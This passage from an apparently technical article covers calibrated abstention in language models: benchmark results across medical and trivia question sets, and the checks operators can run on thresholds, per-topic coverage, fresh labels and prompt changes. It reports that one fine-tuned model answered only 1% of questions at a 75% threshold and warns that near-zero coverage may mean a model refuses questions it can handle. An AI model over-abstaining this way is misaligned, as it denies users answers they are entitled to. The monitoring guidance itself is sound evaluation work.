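| 2 | 67% | 75.5% | 72.8% | 26.0% |
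| 5 | 83% | 87.0% | 85.7% | 5.6% |

All three models scored better than always abstaining would have on both sets. But MedQA was no harder for this model than MedMCQA. Without a penalty, it got 52.5% of the MedQA questions right and 50.1% of the MedMCQA questions. The test therefore shows that trained abstention can still work when the question format changes, but not that it would still work after a drop in accuracy like the one on NQ-Open.

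### Checks for a deployed system

Overall accuracy can be high even when the threshold is badly placed, so an operator should grade the answers just above the threshold. With a 75% threshold, the operator could grade answers with recalibrated scores between 75% and 80%. If clearly fewer than 75% of them are right, the score threshold is too low.

Raising the selector's threshold from 65% to 85% removed answers to about 20% of the TriviaQA questions. The published figures imply that about 79% of those answers were right, which is consistent with their scores of between 65% and 85%. On NQ-Open, only about half of the answers removed this way were right, so the old recalibration was clearly too optimistic there. If a model takes its threshold from the prompt and reports no score, an operator can instead ask the same questions at two nearby thresholds and grade the answers that disappear at the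 stricter one.

Operators should track coverage separately for each topic, which requires no grading. If the system answers as often on an obscure topic as on a familiar one, its confidence on the obscure topic may be inflated. If coverage falls almost to zero, the model could have stopped answering questions it can handle. Both patterns show where to grade more answers, though neither proves that the threshold is wrong.

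The operator also needs new labels for the questions users currently ask, because a statistical guarantee based on old labels doesn't cover a new mix of questions. The sample should include questions on which the system abstained, along with the answers it would have given. Otherwise, the operator can tell when the system makes too many errors but not when it abstains too often. Moon's results suggest starting with at least 200 labels, and more if the threshold is high or the topics vary widely.

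Small changes in wording need testing too. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." to the prompt, the fine-tuned OLMo 3's coverage at a 75% threshold rose from 1% to between 93% and 94%. With the same line added, the copy trained on four thresholds answered 93% of questions. A prompt change can't switch off an external threshold, but it can still change the model's answers and their scores, so the operator should repeat the calibration check after every change to the prompt.
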